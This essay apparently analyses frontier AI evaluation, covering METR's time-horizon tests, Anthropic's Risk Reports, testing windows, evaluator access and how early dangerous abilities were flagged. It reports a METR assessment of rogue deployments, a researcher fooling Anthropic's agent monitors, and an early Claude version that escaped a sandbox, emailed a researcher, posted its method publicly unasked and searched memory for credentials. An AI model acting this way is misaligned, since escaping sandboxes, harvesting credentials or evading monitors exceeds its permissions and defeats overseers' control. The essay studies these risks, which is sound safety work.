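Tasks of 32 hours would also be nearly out of date when they were introduced, because the best models already have time horizons of about 27 hours. At the current pace, horizons will grow tenfold in a year. METR would then need tasks that take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to find ones that models complete half the time. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take people 27,000 hours. Hiring more people would not shorten the seven weeks each attempt takes, and models' horizons would grow by about a third in that time.

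METR could estimate human completion times instead of measuring them, as it already does for some tasks. That would save money but make the human scale less certain for the tasks needed to test the strongest models.

### Sixteen members of staff

Testers can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails a task that any model with that ability would pass. A saturated test provides no such failures. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since its tasks are usually easier than carrying out the threat they represent. The developer learns only the minimum the model can do.

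Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold.

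Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Its most basic objection is that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", meant any chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have believed there was a 40% chance and still chosen it. METR also doubts that people can judge such questions well, because it found in its own randomised trials that developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

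Anthropic had also miscounted, because one of the five people it contacted never answered the question directly. METR proposed saying instead that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the main question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. METR classed these problems and the small sample as minor.

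METR's other objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without giving reasons to think AI research would be automated first. It also considered only full automation, but AI progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested lower risk, but METR still considered outside evidence necessary.

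Some of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. Months of uneventful public use can show that a release was safe, but only after the company has decided to release the model. The review also covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR completed it on 27 April, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview.

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, a description of how much access each person had to the model, and an option such as "less than 1%". It also asked Anthropic to report figures that might give earlier warning, such as trends in the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions.

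### Evidence that doesn't run out

Unsolved problems don't have the ceiling that ordinary tests do. If a model solves one, it can't have memorised the answer, so the solution is strong evidence of ability. But each problem can be used only once, because later models may see the published solution in training. Failure is very weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is.

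Evaluators can also measure how much a model helps people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design can keep distinguishing between strong models as long as the program can still get faster. However, the pilot used only one task and didn't measure how much either model helped compared with no AI.

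METR (2026) used a difficult test and expert judgement to assess Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a task that involved training a small language model quickly, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

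A company's internal records bear more directly on that question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluators estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase.

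Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. The estimate is close to that threshold, and its interval extends well to either side, though the estimate and the threshold may not use the same baseline. Internal records therefore left the same kind of doubt as METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

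## What outside evaluators can find in the time and access they get

An outside evaluator's findings depend on when the developer lets testing start, which version of the model it provides, and how much of its own data it shares.

### A few working days

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing windows disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The list covers only models with a published window, so it may not represent usual practice. The last row below comes from METR's (2026) account of its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. The right-hand column converts calendar time at five business days per week.

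| Model | Year | Evaluator | Access before release | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | METR | 6 days | About 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | METR | About a week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release; three weeks of testing | 15 to 20 |
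| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | AISI | 8 days | About 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | About 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Only the GPT-5 evaluation reached 20 business days, and only if counted from METR's first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 to the release on 7 August. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, 15% of that time.

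The time between testing and release also matters. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it on 12 September. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. If either evaluation had uncovered a dangerous new ability, OpenAI would have had less than a week to add safeguards or postpone the launch.

A short window also leaves little time to fix a faulty test. Turtayev and colleagues raised GPT-4o's hacking score from 26 exercises to 79 by finding and fixing the agent's faults one by one. Suppose running a set of tests, reading the failures and fixing the setup takes three working days. AISI could have done this once with Opus 4.6, while a team with 20 days could do it six times.

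Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 "at this stage" because it had too little time with the model and expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. According to miclchen, Apollo got one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. Declining was more honest than offering reassurance after a few days' work, but Anthropic still released the model without Apollo's formal assessment.

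### What each kind of access adds

More time doesn't help if the evaluator has the wrong kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access lets them see all of them. The table combines these categories with results from the elicitation and sandbagging experiments.

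| Access | What testers can do with it | What they can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered interface | Attack the safeguards that customers will face | Whether those safeguards work |
| Model without refusals or filters | Look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal |
| Raw reasoning | Read how the model reached its answer | Whether it cheated, gave up or misread the task |
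| Token probabilities | Measure the chance of a rare answer directly | How close a model with a score of zero is to succeeding |
| Activations and fine-tuning | Try to bring out hidden abilities | Whether a little training would raise the score |
| Several checkpoints | Follow an ability through training | When it formed, and whether results from one version apply to another |
| Internal records | Compare outside results with the company's own | How fast its models are improving, and whether its claims match its data |

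Evaluators can save a great deal of time if they have access to a model's token probabilities. If a model gives the right one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only sample needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with token probabilities can read that 1-in-1,000 chance from a single query. This works for short answers but not for a day of software work, because a model could complete that work in countless different ways.

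The EU's Code requires companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. This is sensible, but the company has to know how large the jump is before the evaluators arrive, and a narrow new skill might not show up in the model's general scores.

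Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a model that doesn't refuse requests, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let testers run an analysis without copying the weights.

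Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, namely their test questions. An evaluator who sends these questions through a company's servers has to trust the company not to train on them.

### Testing before the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access only to the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is hard to dispute, since the final checkpoint didn't exist yet. Evaluators working inside the company would have had a chance to catch the problem, but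 they might still have missed it.

Apollo adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. An evaluator with only an interface to the model can't check that. UK AISI also favours testing at several points: when a model beats the previous best during training, when its developer adds major tools after release, and when outside research produces better ways to elicit its abilities.

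For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions with unpublished evidence. A month later, METR (2025) announced that it would assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of single models.

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR carried out its first assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against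 attempts to find it or shut it down.

METR relied partly on evidence it could not have got by prompting the models. For example, it concluded from information about their architecture that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Separately, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught these attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

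METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to partners in April. The companies learned of METR's findings sooner, from private reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. It proposes starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions those agents have, and the alignment of the models. This list doesn't include measuring new abilities, although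 an evaluator already inside the company could add that more easily.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in mid-November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will know what the team could not examine.

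*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access within an agreed scope falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. With an employee's access, an evaluator might come across a new ability that the agreed scope left out because nobody had thought to ask about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

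### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest test so far of what deep access can reveal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try the unreleased models themselves or ask to.

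Anthropic also gave METR the date each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. According to Mowshowitz, the newer internal models make it much less plausible that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone. The internal models also raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

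The figure of 1.9 compares the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with the growth before then. Its 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. nostalgebraist found that Anthropic had missed the general speed-up of 2024, and this slow start would also make its later acceleration look larger. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doubled its pace.

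Access mattered most for judging whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August 2026 Risk Report described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that Anthropic might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

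METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it describes, which is about as long as time horizons take to double. That week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models past its threshold for automated research, so finding out late that a model has crossed it could mean that the company takes on those duties late.

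### What the redactions left open

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster.

As a result, outsiders can't determine how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

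Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers had become faster would have good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and the compute for experiments $C$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

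If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$, which is less than half the gain from doubling both. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute isn't the same as the compute researchers use for experiments.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which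 METR treated as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's records might show whether its compute for experiments had grown in this way. METR saw data on compute, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which readers also have to take on trust.

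### Independence, secrecy and delay

Deep access can make evaluators dependent on the companies they assess. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts access and free use of their models. It still needs their goodwill. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies withdraw without the public knowing, as long as they had not yet approved any private information for publication. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

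METR faced similar pressures in its work with Anthropic. One member of its team had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR disclosed all of these weaknesses, and its findings were not obviously softened. It said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had reported not crossing. Shorter tests don't guarantee independence either. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

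Secrecy is a harder problem, because the evidence that best explains a company's progress is also the most useful to its rivals. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. This is better than relying on the company's word, but readers can do little with a conclusion alone, as the argument over AI's share of the acceleration shows. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first without publishing anything secret. Secrecy should also be less of a problem for many dangerous abilities, because a hacking score, for example, reveals much less about how to build a better model than an estimate of algorithmic progress does.

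Delay is the weakest objection to embedded evaluators, because they can build and debug their tests on earlier checkpoints, then use the last few days to check whether the final version differs. If outsiders can start only when the final checkpoint is ready, 20 business days of testing may hold up a release by four weeks, and companies have strong commercial reasons to allow less. Embedded evaluators do take up staff time, and Frontier Model Forum notes that they can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it. Even so, a team that has followed a model for months could learn more from three days with the final version than AISI could from three days with Opus 4.6.

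## How early past warnings came

Companies and evaluators have published enough dates to work out the lead time for a few abilities. Few companies give the exact day staff first noticed an ability, so "by" in the table marks the latest possible date.

| Case | First internal sign | First outside test | First public statement | Product | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general ability | August 2022 | From August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 February 2023 (Bing); 14 March (ChatGPT) | 5 to 7 months |
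| OpenAI's olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 | July 2025 (graders) | 19 July 2025 | 27 November 2025, from DeepSeek | 131 days, or none |
| OpenAI, biological weapons | By 25 February 2025 | No date published | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 142 days |
| Claude Opus 4, chemical and biological weapons | By 24 February 2025 | No date published | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
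| Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | By 24 February 2026, for general strength | March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April (partners); 9 June (general model, hacking blocked) | 42 or 105 days from internal use |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | By 5 December 2026 | December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | None yet | Still open |

### GPT-4 and the search engine

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangerous uses. The public first used the model, without knowing it, on 7 February 2023, when Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine. Microsoft did not confirm that Bing ran on GPT-4 until 14 March, the day OpenAI announced the model. Counting from the end of August, the lead time was 160 days before the Bing launch and 195 days before GPT-4's release in ChatGPT.

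The experts tested versions of GPT-4 that differed somewhat from what customers got. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not. The center could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts. Within days of Bing's launch, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot declared its love or made threats, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. This behavior was more a propensity of Microsoft's version than a capability of GPT-4, but half a year of expert testing had not kept it out of the product.

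### An olympiad medal, and a model already on sale

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Three former medallists had graded the proofs, and the score was enough for a gold medal. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) noted that OpenAI would not release the model for months, and used it as an example of an ability that exists only inside a company.

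On 27 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model anyone can download, and reported that it also achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. The lead time was therefore 131 days.

But there may have been no lead time at all. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Huang and Yang (2025) published *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, in which they got five correct solutions from a Google model that had been generally available since June. Their scaffold made the model write a solution, search it for errors and revise it until it passed repeated checks. With a simpler method, the same model had earned less than a third of the marks. In their first version, they also suggested a method to the model for two of the problems, which weakens that result, though they later dropped the hints. Anyone willing to build the scaffold could already get an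 ability that had seemed months from release.

### Two alarms about biology

OpenAI's warnings about biology were unusually explicit. Its *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025 described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and predicted that they would soon be able to do so. On 18 June, in *Preparing for Future AI Capabilities in Biology*, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. It released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High, on 17 July, 142 days after the first warning and 29 days after the second.

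OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done the same two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February had already led it to believe that the next model might well need stronger safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with the model's help and 25% without it.

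In both cases the company based its forecast on the previous model's results and had its safeguards working on the day of release. This is the best evidence that a lead time of about three months can be useful. It's harder to say whether the warnings were correct.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Written tests gave good reason for concern. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) asked practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

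A laboratory trial that summer gave a very different impression. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for tasks that stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group.

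With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI help had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

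Someone who had seen only o3's written score would have expected much more. A novice has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the work by hand, none of which a written test measures. The trial doesn't prove the 2025 alarms false, since both companies had said only that they could not rule out the danger. But if lead time is counted from a test score, it may begin well before anyone can do real harm with the model.

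### Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. On 24 February, after early signs in training and a 24-hour review, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. METR tested an early version during a limited window in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected partners. METR published its estimate of the model's time horizon on 8 May. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that it was the first Mythos-class model for general use.

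Anthropic has not published when staff first saw how well Mythos Preview could hack, but tests of the previous model, Opus 4.6, offer a clue. Working with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff later made this task into a formal test with 250 trials, run without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably and exploited four distinct flaws across two versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

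Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which showed that the ability was already present at a very low rate. A test with ten attempts would probably have given it a score of zero. Forecasting from rare successes relies on this kind of signal. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's combined ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete one.

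The British institute's outside tests also showed that the model was a step up. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

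In those tests the model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but that result was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early checkpoint from the much stronger version that partners received in April, and reports that AISI saw the later version complete the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts. A tester who relied on the earlier failure would have misinformed partners about the model they were using.

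### Which date counts as the product

Fable 5 did not bring Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the public. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5's safeguards pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Even after OpenAI built a comparably strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* described hacking ability at this level as limited to the two companies' access programmes. The 105 days to June are therefore a minimum warning time for hacking.

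But a competitor can shorten the lead time. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. AISI later found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but that the April version was much better at building attacks. Anthropic had little control over when attackers would get a model nearly as good as its own, even though it could decide when to sell Mythos.

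Defenders did use the time. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Delaney and Acharya had argued in 2025 for using the period before release in this way, as an "adaptation buffer". However, AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that while the public waits, the company can use the model to build a stronger one, and fewer outsiders understand what it can do. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too.

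That argument is strongest for risks that arise inside the company. The delay has a clear benefit when the risk comes from flaws in other people's software, because defenders can repair them. A developer can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave partners the model months before it gave the public a restricted one.

### What a 24-hour review missed

Anthropic reviewed the model before internal use to make sure it would not damage internal systems, and the model passed. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It admits that it was not aware of this level of risk when it first deployed those versions.

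In one test, a simulated user told an early version of a model to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step attack, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched computers' memory for passwords and similar credentials, and sometimes found them.

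Anthropic had at least 42 days' warning of Mythos Preview's hacking ability before partners got the model, but it learned how recklessly the model might use that ability only after staff had started working with it. Automated audits had not revealed how serious this recklessness could be, because they could not easily imitate long working sessions on networked computers. Training had shown loosely similar behaviour, but staff could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

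### How far above the trend

Anthropic also measured how much faster its models' general ability was improving than before. It fitted one straight line to its best models' AECI scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. It tried the dates of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first.

The range is wide because the later line has very few points. With the break at Opus 4.6, it depends almost entirely on the step from that model to Mythos Preview, whose announcements were 61 days apart. A ratio of 4.3 would mean

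$$4.3 \times 2 \text{ months} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

of progress at the old pace in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads a later version of Anthropic's chart as about six months of progress in two. Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

The jump was smaller relative to the whole industry. When outsiders converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on the trend for all companies combined. Anthropic had been behind, so it may have caught up. Todd considers both that explanation and a one-off increase in training compute plausible. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was larger. Anthropic credits specific advances by human researchers but disclosed the details only to outside reviewers.

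The AECI jump didn't serve as an early warning, because Anthropic introduced this way of measuring acceleration with Mythos Preview and published the result on the day partners got the model.

For hacking alone, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn flaws into attacks. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), which would have reached that level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

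Epoch AI found much weaker evidence for a leap in discovering flaws. The surge in recorded flaws coincided with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw, along with four false positives.

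### Had anyone forecast it?

No published forecast seems to have predicted a jump of this size in hacking by April. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

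Forecasters had underestimated progress in AI hacking before. In a 2025 forecasting competition, progress on the Cybench hacking challenges was faster than the combined forecast, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Apollo Research's forecast for the same benchmark also seems to have been too low. Underestimates year after year suggest that a developer choosing a safety buffer should expect hacking ability to improve faster than the trend predicts.

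Forecasts of software ability were not much better. On 20 April 2026, thirteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking forecasters how long a task models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best published figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions. On 8 May, METR published its result for Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this nearly matched the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

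METR had tested that model in March, so most of the progress the forecasters expected by December had already happened before the survey opened. Anyone who fits a trend to public results has this problem, and it gets worse as companies keep their strongest models unreleased for longer.

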